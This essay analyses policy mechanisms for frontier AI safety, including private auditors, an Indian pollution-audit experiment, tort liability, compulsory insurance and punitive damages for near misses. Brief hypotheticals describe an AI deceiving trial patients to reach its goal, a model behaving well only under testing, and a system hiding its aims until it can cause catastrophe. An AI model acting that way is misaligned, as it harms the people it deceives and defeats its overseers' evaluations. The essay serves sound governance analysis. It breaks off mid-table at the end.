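Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The private bodies in the resulting bills are usually called independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

The first prominent attempt was California's SB 813, which Fathom supported. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would have protected developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session, but according to other accounts it was signed on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, a bill about AI auditors. It is therefore unclear whether the liability shield is current California law.

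Connecticut passed a broad AI law in the spring of 2026 that includes a pilot of several years, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. This partial protection resembles the weaker versions of Ball's scheme. It makes a lax standard less dangerous, because the developer in the example above, which dropped its safeguards after getting a certificate, could still lose a lawsuit. But the smaller the legal benefit, the fewer companies will pay for a certificate.

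The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July, is closer to the original. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Illinois has also chosen mandatory audits, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the IVO model.

| Scheme | Do developers have to take part? | What a developer gains |
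|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Permission to operate |
| Ball's proposal | No | Immunity from tort claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it | No | A shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if they are among the largest | Compliance with the law |

If audits are mandatory, lawmakers can set as demanding a standard as they like, because developers do not have to be persuaded to take part. But a mandate does not remove auditors' incentive to be lenient and may strengthen it, since a careless developer that could have ignored a voluntary scheme will now look for a lenient auditor.

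### Choosing and paying one's own judge

An AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, so an IVO that refused to certify a client could lose it to a competitor. Bova et al. likewise expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably. The essay would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk also pays for mistakes. The next section examines this alternative.

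The threat of losing a licence works against this temptation, but its strength depends on how many clients an auditor has. Suppose an auditor has n clients that each bring in the same profit, and one of them is unsafe. If the auditor reports this, the client leaves and n − 1 remain. If it hides the problem, it keeps all n unless the government finds out, with probability d, and takes away its licence. Honesty pays if

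n − 1 ≥ n(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/n.

An auditor with 20 clients stays honest if the government would discover 5% of false reports. With two clients, the government would have to discover half of them, and an auditor with a single client has nothing to lose by lying. If a few frontier developers divided their business among five IVOs, most of the IVOs would have one or two such clients. The IVOs could also certify smaller companies, but a large developer would probably pay far more than the others, which has the same effect as having few clients.

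Private regulators could fail as credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2007–8. The agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, missed serious new risks, as Clark and Hadfield discussed in their original proposal. A study cited by the economists who ran the experiment described below compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

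Supporters of private regulation have several answers to the concern that companies will corrupt their regulators. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government audits the private regulators and makes rules to protect their integrity. Bova and colleagues argue that even a powerful company would find it hard to corrupt many regulators with overlapping responsibilities, although they did not model corruption. But if a company is free to choose its regulator, it can pick the most lenient one and doesn't need to corrupt them all.

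Under Ball's proposal, if the government revokes a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax body, because a disaster caused by another client could lead the government to revoke the licence and leave the developer open to lawsuits. Ball also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry.

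The collective penalty should have some effect, but developers would weigh it against what they save by choosing a lax body. Suppose legal protection is worth $100 million to a developer and a lax body is 3 percentage points more likely to lose its licence. Choosing that body costs the developer $3 million on average, so the developer still chooses it if the easier standard saves $5 million. A developer that could quickly get a certificate elsewhere would lose even less. The government might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, because that would punish careful companies along with careless ones. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

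### An experiment with environmental auditors

Outside AI, economists have tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

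The system already had many of the safeguards now proposed for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Some audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that the auditors did not always take them.

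The experiment included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms under this system. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
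- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without telling anyone in advance which ones they would check.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The engineers also checked some of these auditors' measurements near the end of the experiment, and 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

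Under the new arrangement, false readings of this kind fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly for the plants in the new arrangement. This suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, rather than that the arrangement attracted more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. This may be the most important result for AI policy, since it shows that honest audits can change companies' behavior as well as the contents of audit reports.

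The old arrangement resembles a system in which developers choose and pay their IVOs. It shows that certification and the threat of losing it can achieve very little if nobody checks the auditors. By the formula above, an auditor with 15 plants, the most one team could audit in a year, would stay honest if the regulator discovered 7% of false reports. The regulator probably discovered a smaller share, because it did little more than formally review the reports it received.

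The new arrangement also resembles a vigilant incentive. The auditors received their fee whether or not they found a violation, and in the second year they earned less if a check showed they had been inaccurate.

### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy had a separate effect, but that evidence comes from comparing periods and auditors, not from random assignment. A lawmaker who adopted only the central fund, or only the repeat measurements, could not count on the same results. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

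Checking an AI auditor would be harder. An engineer can remeasure the same pollutant at the same chimney a few weeks later, but there is no agreed measure of a model's safety, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions. A model that behaves well only during tests could mislead both. Repeat checks would still reveal whether an auditor had claimed tests it never ran or misreported results, the kind of dishonesty that the experiment reduced.

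Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Hundreds of firms could learn to measure smoke and waste water, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Developers would also worry about giving confidential information to an auditor they had not chosen. Ball hopes that private bodies will specialise, for example in open-weight models or robotics, which would leave even fewer auditors in each field.

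In their original proposal, Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to invent better methods because they compete for clients, which only works if clients can choose. But in Gujarat, competition for clients had produced cheap and inaccurate audits. A government could instead assign developers to auditors, pay the auditors from a levy on the industry, and give more work to those whose findings held up best under repeat checks, so that auditors compete to be accurate. The government would have to judge their accuracy well, but a vigilant incentive already requires that.

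This reform suits a mandatory audit better than a voluntary one. If the audit were voluntary, a developer that could not choose its auditor might decide a certificate was no longer worth having, especially if it gave only limited help in court. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, the developer could not opt out of the audit, so lawmakers could take away its choice of auditor without losing its participation.

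## Liability and compulsory insurance

Under the schemes in the previous section, an auditor that misses a dangerous flaw can lose its fee or licence, but the people the model harms still bear the loss. Liability moves that loss to the developer. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm its models cause will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Liability doesn't require officials to know which precautions those are, but writing a fixed standard would. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this the main advantage of liability. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems yet. He wants to give them the job of finding out how, because they have most of the expertise.

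### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. Lawyers call such a person or company judgment-proof.

Let x be what a developer spends on precautions, p the chance of an accident given that spending, h the harm and y the developer's assets. Society does best if the developer keeps x + p·h as low as possible. The developer instead minimises

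x + p·min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the developer has $10 billion. A precaution costing $0.5 billion a year would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The yearly costs, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 0.50 |
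| Expected harm to others | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Total cost to society | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total cost to the developer | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The precaution saves society $400 million a year and costs the developer $410 million a year, so the developer doesn't take it. The developer would need assets of about $56 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

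The developer may also release models that it shouldn't. If a model earns $0.2 billion a year and the developer skips the precaution, the developer nets $0.1 billion while society loses $0.8 billion. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

The problem is slightly smaller if companies are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A developer that takes the precaution then owes nothing, so assets of $50 billion are enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But victims must prove the developer was careless, and they bear the remaining risk.

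### What compulsory insurance can and cannot fix

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the example, full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year, and nine tenths of that would pay for harm the developer could not pay for anyway. A law can require the developer to buy cover, but the effect on safety then depends on what the insurer can see.

An insurer that can check whether the developer has taken the precaution can charge a premium of $1 billion without it and $0.1 billion with it. The developer saves $0.9 billion in premiums by spending $0.5 billion, so it takes the precaution. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take care. Compulsory insurance could then increase the risk. Suppose a cheaper precaution achieved the same reduction in risk for $50 million. The uninsured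 developer would take it to save $90 million in expected damages, but the insured one would not.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that only companies with a minimum level of assets may take part. A minimum of $56 billion would leave only developers with enough at stake to take the precaution, whether or not anyone inspects them. It would also exclude smaller developers whose models were worth more than the harm they risked. Compulsory insurance is better than an asset minimum if insurers can observe how much care developers take, but it may be worse if they can't.

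A policy covering about $46 billion of the $100 billion, on top of the developer's own $10 billion, would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, which would leave the developer and its insurer with $20 billion at stake between them.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance will not help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or no working courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for this risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. The victims would receive punitive damages on top of compensation for their injuries.

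Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives some of them, and they suffer serious side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for what each plaintiff should receive:

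S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

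In the interview, Weil mentions a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American agencies use, that makes N $1 billion. Suppose also that the system does $200 million of compensable harm, half of it by deceiving patients and half through ordinary dosing errors. Two patients who each lost $2 million would receive the following (the injuries and elasticities are invented):

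| Cause of the injury | EP | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by the system | 0.9 | $2 million | $18 million |
| Ordinary dosing error | 0.1 | $2 million | $2 million |

Together, the patients would receive $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals N. Most of it would go to the deceived patients because preventing deception would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

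The developer's expected cost matches the risk it created only if courts define CT as the compensable harm expected when the system was released. Suppose that, at release, the system had a 10% chance of causing any accident, so the expected compensable harm was $20 million rather than $200 million. With a CT of $20 million, the patients together receive $10 billion. The developer had a 10% chance of paying that, so its expected cost was $1 billion, as Weil intends. But he also suggests that courts could estimate how much harm the system actually did. CT would then be $200 million, the total award would be $1 billion, and the developer's expected cost would be $100 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

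### How many near misses there would be

The awards can also become too large to collect. Weil's example includes a one in a million chance of human extinction, which adds $80 billion to N, counting only the eight billion people alive today at $10 million each. Many developers would be unable to pay the resulting punitive damages.

The scheme therefore needs many small accidents for each catastrophe, so that no single award has to be enormous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, explains that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable limit if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times the limit if there are ten. With a limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion (the million deaths in the example) in the first case and $100 billion (about 10,000 deaths) in the second.

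Nobody knows the real ratio. A system that hid its aims until it could do great damage might give no warning. Developers could also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula discourages this to some extent, because reducing CT alone leaves the total punitive damages unchanged, unless a developer prevents every small accident and so leaves no one able to sue it. In his replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his framework would not work well if developers expected near misses to be rare.

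For such cases he wants legislatures to require insurance, in amounts that increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. Even a developer that thought the danger was imaginary would have to persuade an insurer to cover the risk before training or releasing a model.

### What the law would have to change

American law would have to change in several ways. Under negligence law, courts ask only whether a company took the usual precautions. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran the standard tests would probably not be liable, even if it knew its safeguards were weak.

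He wants courts to apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting or keeping a tiger, and could decide that training advanced AI is another. State legislatures could also require them to apply it.

Punitive damages are a bigger obstacle. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far they can exceed compensation. With the risk of extinction included, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation in the clinical trial would average 405 to 1. Weil thinks common-law courts have the power to make the first two changes, but he considers legislation more likely.

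Legislation would also tell developers in advance what they would owe. A court can announce a rule only by deciding a case, which may come too late if AI develops quickly. Weil also proposes that courts interpret foreseeable harm broadly and count the value of a life to the person who lost it, which American wrongful-death damages mostly leave out. A statute could send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety.

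Juries would have to estimate N, on which experts disagree by orders of magnitude. Weil is not very worried about this, because random errors would cancel out as long as juries were not biased in one direction. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), independent researcher Cristian Trout objects that developers would learn little from such a noisy signal about which risks to reduce, and that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than reducing risk.

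In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects to strict liability for AI in general because it would duplicate insurance that people already have. A patient with health insurance, for example, would pay for similar protection again through the price of the AI system. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could therefore leave victims worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost of insurance. This argument seems stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, which few people's own policies would cover.

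### Lessons from nuclear power

Trout would copy much of US nuclear liability law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 spreads the cost of a nuclear accident over three layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, has layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly.

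Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the idea to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. He proposes that a frontier developer's liability for them be:

- strict, so that victims need not prove carelessness;
- exclusive, so that victims can sue only the developer and not, for example, the hospital that used its model;
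- limited by a cap, with compulsory insurance.

Trout favors exclusive liability because he thinks developers can prevent such accidents most cheaply, especially as AI systems act more independently of the people using them. Insurers also wouldn't have to set aside money for several defendants in the same accident. The drawback is that a careless hospital would owe nothing.

Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a cap on liability is less generous to them than it sounds. Trout would set the cap well above what they could afford and require insurance up to that level. In the earlier example, any cap above $56 billion would make the developer take the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it had. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. The Price-Anderson Act is less ambitious because it caps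 liability at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

Weil rejects liability caps for AI. In his view, the Price-Anderson model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can require it directly, but nobody can write such rules for frontier AI yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the nuclear system with nurturing the industry, whereas Weil says that the cap and the strict safety rules together stifled it almost entirely. The first account is about the early decades and the second is mostly about what followed, so both could be right.

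Trout gives another reason for compulsory insurance. The developer that wins a race may well be the one that most underestimated the danger, since more cautious rivals would have slowed down. Compulsory insurance would make that developer pay a premium before anything goes wrong, based on someone else's estimate of the risk instead of its own optimistic one.

### A government fee for uninsurable risks

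Private insurers could not cover the largest catastrophes, so Trout proposes that the government insure them and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If a run had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the fee would be $1 billion, the same amount as the punitive damages in Weil's scheme. The developer would be certain to owe the fee, without a near miss having to occur first.

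The hard part is estimating the risk. Trout proposes surveying independent experts and developers and paying them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 20% of the group to call a disaster likely and 30% did, those 30% earn the bonus. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do. So if they believe most other people are answering honestly, they expect their own honest answer to be more common than predicted.

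Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee, but the answer would still affect its rivals' fees, so the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. A large enough bonus for honest answers could outweigh both incentives, but the estimates could still be inaccurate because the respondents may all be wrong.

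Trout criticises the government's fees for insuring nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His own fee could have the same defect, because he recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, and his sample survey question covers only that measure. A developer could then lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by adding safeguards. To fix this, the survey would need to cover how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

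The money would go towards safety research through a scheme that favours projects with broad support. In its standard form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give a project $1 million each, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the full $4 million, the project receives no extra money. A developer could cheat by splitting its $4 million among four front organisations, so the scheme needs checks against fraud and collusion. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing.

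### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent accidents, and some have acted on it. The first example in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products. In 1959 they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which lobbied for airbags and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

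Trout and colleagues say that this institute contributed to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the 20th century. They don't say how much it contributed, and it didn't exist until more than half of that century had passed. They also have a stake in the argument, because Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded a company that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it.

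Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because major accidents are rare. One group of American insurers has a monopoly on nuclear liability cover and sends engineers to inspect plants. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute showed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's top two executives lost their jobs. Trout reports that commentators have found the institute very effective. But its power came partly from the threat of government action, so its success doesn't show what insurers could do without a strong regulator.

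Some empirical research exists on cyber insurance, the closest existing market to AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites work by Talesh on how cyber insurers act as de facto regulators by turning contested risks into conditions for cover. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) standard in the industry. These examples show that insurers can change what companies do. To show that insurers also reduce losses, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without the insurers' conditions.

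There are also reasons to expect less from insurers. They normally set prices from past claims, and no one has claims data on AI catastrophes. If insurers compete, none has much reason to pay for safety research that also benefits its rivals, and a strict insurer may lose clients to a lenient one. Trout thinks these obstacles would disappear in this market because insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover. Clients then couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer, and the pool would keep the full benefit of its research. But a pool without competitors could overcharge, so he suggests that the government regulate premiums or that developers insure each other.

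An insurer also pays for losses only up to its policy limit. If that limit is $50 million, the precaution in the earlier example would save the insurer $450,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer would have no reason to spend more than that on inspecting a developer, even though the precaution prevents $900 million of expected harm.

Losses that happen together are another problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $200 million in any year is below 1 in 500. If all the clients use the same AI model and any failure hits all of them at once, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb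 a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. But the industry cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

### The insurance market in 2026

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have responded by asking state regulators for permission to leave AI out of ordinary business policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for most American commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI.

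Other insurers have begun to sell cover. HSB, a division of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March, and QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act for companies that can show they comply with its governance rules. Munich Re provides up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. For comparison, a solar company is suing Google for more than $110 million over a false AI summary in Google's search results.

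Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of these insurers, said such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The biggest developers can pay many claims themselves, so they are not judgment-proof against ordinary accidents, but a major disaster could exceed their resources.

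This is a serious practical problem for both Weil and Trout. If a law required $50 billion of coverage today, no developer could buy it, and the law would effectively ban training the models it applied to. If it required only as much coverage as the market sells, it would barely change a developer's incentives. Weil would start with a low limit for what counts as insurable and raise it whenever a company showed that it could buy more.

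Some in the industry have called for the federal government to cover the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports a government backstop like the one for nuclear power, in return for security measures, transparency and premiums. The incentive to take precautions would depend heavily on how much developers and their insurers had to pay first. If they paid only the first $10 billion in the earlier example, the precaution would save them $90 million a year, the same amount it saves the uninsured developer. The backstop would compensate victims without making anyone more careful, unless the government charged for it according to risk.

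Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. In October its head of insurance broking told insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look for other insurers. For now, most policies don't mention AI. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under such policies. Insurers have little reason to inspect this risk because they haven't priced it.

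The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested using insurance to strengthen the voluntary accord of September. If a company's own controls reported a safety problem, the insurer could in some cases refuse to cover the personal liability of the company's executives. This would give executives a strong reason to fix the problems they heard about, but also a reason to avoid hearing about them.

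### The state of liability law

Congress has not settled who should pay for harm from frontier AI. The competing federal proposals are unlikely to advance soon, according to a law firm's October 2026 note on Mondaq. They differ partly on whether to shield developers from liability. Opponents of a shield, some of them in the industry, argue that the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage risk properly.

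The states have moved further. Some offer legal protection in return for audits, as the previous section described, while others make it easier to sue. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026) report in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* that laws passed in 2025 gave people new rights to sue over harm from AI. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

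Legal scholars also disagree about how far strict liability should reach. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case, depending on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure against it. For example, a company offering an AI financial adviser should not be liable whenever markets fall, because it can't prevent the fall and no one can insure against it. Catastrophes are difficult cases under this test because developers are best placed to prevent them, but nobody can fully insure against them.

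## What the proposals have in common and how well tested they are

Under liability, no one has to judge how safe an AI system was until after harm occurs, when a court can do so. Most of the other proposals require that judgment earlier. The table compares all seven groups of proposals, with the most relevant laws or bills in the last column.

| Proposal | Whose incentives change | What someone must measure | Who enforces it | What happens to those who stay out | Main evidence | Legal status |
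|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Racing developers | Profits | Courts, if the recipients sue | They keep all their profits | Proof in a model | No known signatory; a bill for public stakes in AI companies |
| Agreements on pace | Developers or states | Compute spent on research | Governments or treaty inspectors | They benefit from others' restraint, unless members cut off trade or chips | Proofs, calibrated calculations, arms control | A voluntary accord on audits, with no limit on speed |
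| Subsidies and rewards | Developers and their customers | Safety spending or results | Tax and purchasing officials | They lose the reward | Simulations, orphan-drug credits | Safety credits only proposed |
| Minimum standards | Developers and specialists | Safety of the model or the finished product | A regulator | They cannot sell in that market | Proofs, simulations | Some duties under the EU's AI Act |
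| Auctions and bets | Developers seeking approval | A safety score | A regulator | They get no licence or reward | Proofs, simulations, small image classifiers | Academic proposals |
| Private regulators | Auditors, and through them developers | Safety outcomes and the accuracy of audits | Licensed private bodies that the government checks | They break the law, or lose legal protection if the scheme is voluntary | Simulations, an experiment with pollution auditors | A pilot in Connecticut; a federal bill |
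| Liability and insurance | Developers and insurers | Harm, and the care a developer takes | Courts and insurers | They remain liable, and cannot operate if cover is compulsory | Proofs, the history of insurance | Ordinary tort law; compulsory cover only proposed |

### What nearly all of them need

Only the windfall clause can work without anyone assessing safety, because it depends on profits. An agreement on pace restricts compute, but its negotiators still have to judge how dangerous a given pace would be. An insurer has to judge a developer's care before setting a premium. The other four groups of proposals need someone to measure safety, or spending as a proxy for it, before a model causes harm.

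Measuring safety is harder than the formal models make it look. Laufer and colleagues represent every kind of harm with a single number, from physical injuries to damage to civil liberties and the environment. Tsoy also uses an abstract notion of safety, and points out that anyone deploying real AI systems needs metrics and evaluation methods. Suppose a developer makes its model harder to use for a biological attack but worse at giving medical advice. A regulator using a single score has to decide how much bad advice would cancel out the gain, and the formal models don't include a way to decide this.

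The proposals also need an enforcer that gains from doing its job well. Many of the models assume one. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators instead choose whether to regulate effectively, while users, developers and media commentators also make choices. Regulators bear a cost for regulating effectively and benefit when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. A regulator with these incentives will do careful audits only if they attract enough extra users. If full adoption were worth 10 to the regulator and careful audits cost 2 (invented figures), the audits would have to raise adoption by 20 percentage points to cover their cost. If users could not tell careful audits from careless ones, the regulator could do careless audits and save the 2 without reducing adoption.

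The strongest developers matter most to safety, but they often have the least reason to join. A developer with a comfortable lead would refuse a windfall clause, and the United States and China could best withstand the trade penalties in a treaty. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of dangerous technology. Such a bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping it. But the leader must have discoveries that are valuable to the laggard and do not help it build that technology. These may be hard to find in general-purpose AI, where the same advance often has many uses.

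### How far the evidence goes

All seven groups have at least one result proved in a mathematical model. A proof shows what follows from the model's assumptions, such as how large a fine has to be if a company cares only about profit, but not whether real companies behave like the ones in the model.

All of the seven proposals except the windfall clause and liability also have simulations or other computer calculations. Simulations help when a game is too complicated to solve by hand, and they can show how often a result holds across many cases. But the simulated companies follow rules that the researchers wrote, so their results are not evidence of how actual companies would respond.

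None of the seven proposals has support from a laboratory experiment that tested the policy on people. Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people behave in a race and list transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdown as extensions for later work. Some of these tests would be cheap. Researchers could let the players in half of the pairs promise each other to choose Safe before the race begins, then compare them with pairs that could not. The players would still be individuals with a few pounds at stake, but the comparison would show whether such a promise changes their choices.

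Four of the seven proposals draw on results from other fields: arms control for agreements on pace, drug research for subsidies, pollution audits for private regulators, and nuclear, fire and cyber insurance for liability. Only the work on pollution audits includes a randomised experiment. The other evidence is mostly historical, so other factors may explain the outcomes. The windfall clause also has some precedents, but they concern whether a company can bind itself to pay, not whether the promise makes anyone more careful.

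None of the seven proposals has field evidence that it makes AI safer. The studies behind them do not measure how any developer's safety work changed after the developer became subject to such a rule. Some evidence may come, because Connecticut has a pilot, insurers have begun to sell AI cover, and six companies have signed an accord.

Agreement between papers is also weaker support than it seems, because many of them build on the same earlier models. Bova and colleagues based their windfall model on the 2013 race model and, for simplicity, considered only the case in which every company knows every other's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalised the same 2013 model. The models of rewards, sanctions and auditors all use the evolutionary race model of Han and colleagues, and the online experiment uses a similar one. A questionable assumption in one of the earlier models can therefore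 affect several proposals.

Some of this work has passed peer review, including the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in 2024. Reviewers can check whether a model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but they have little data on AI races for checking the assumptions.

### Weak standards: when the advice reverses

Laufer and colleagues find that a weak safety standard for specialists can make a product less safe, while Tsoy finds that it cannot. Their results differ mainly because they assume different contracts. In the earlier example with two companies, the weak standard makes the product less safe if the companies share revenue, but not if they deduct the specialist's safety costs before sharing it.

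Real contracts could fall between the two. Let t be the share of the specialist's safety costs that the companies deduct before dividing the money equally. With x again standing for the safety of the developer's model and y for that of the finished product, the profits become

developer: [y − t(y − x)²]/2 − x²,

specialist: [y + t(y − x)²]/2 − (y − x)².

Setting t to 0 gives the revenue-sharing case, and setting it to 1 gives the case in which the companies share the safety costs too. Solving these equations gives the following results:

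| Share of costs deducted first (t) | Safety with no rule | Lowest safety under a weak standard | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 25% |
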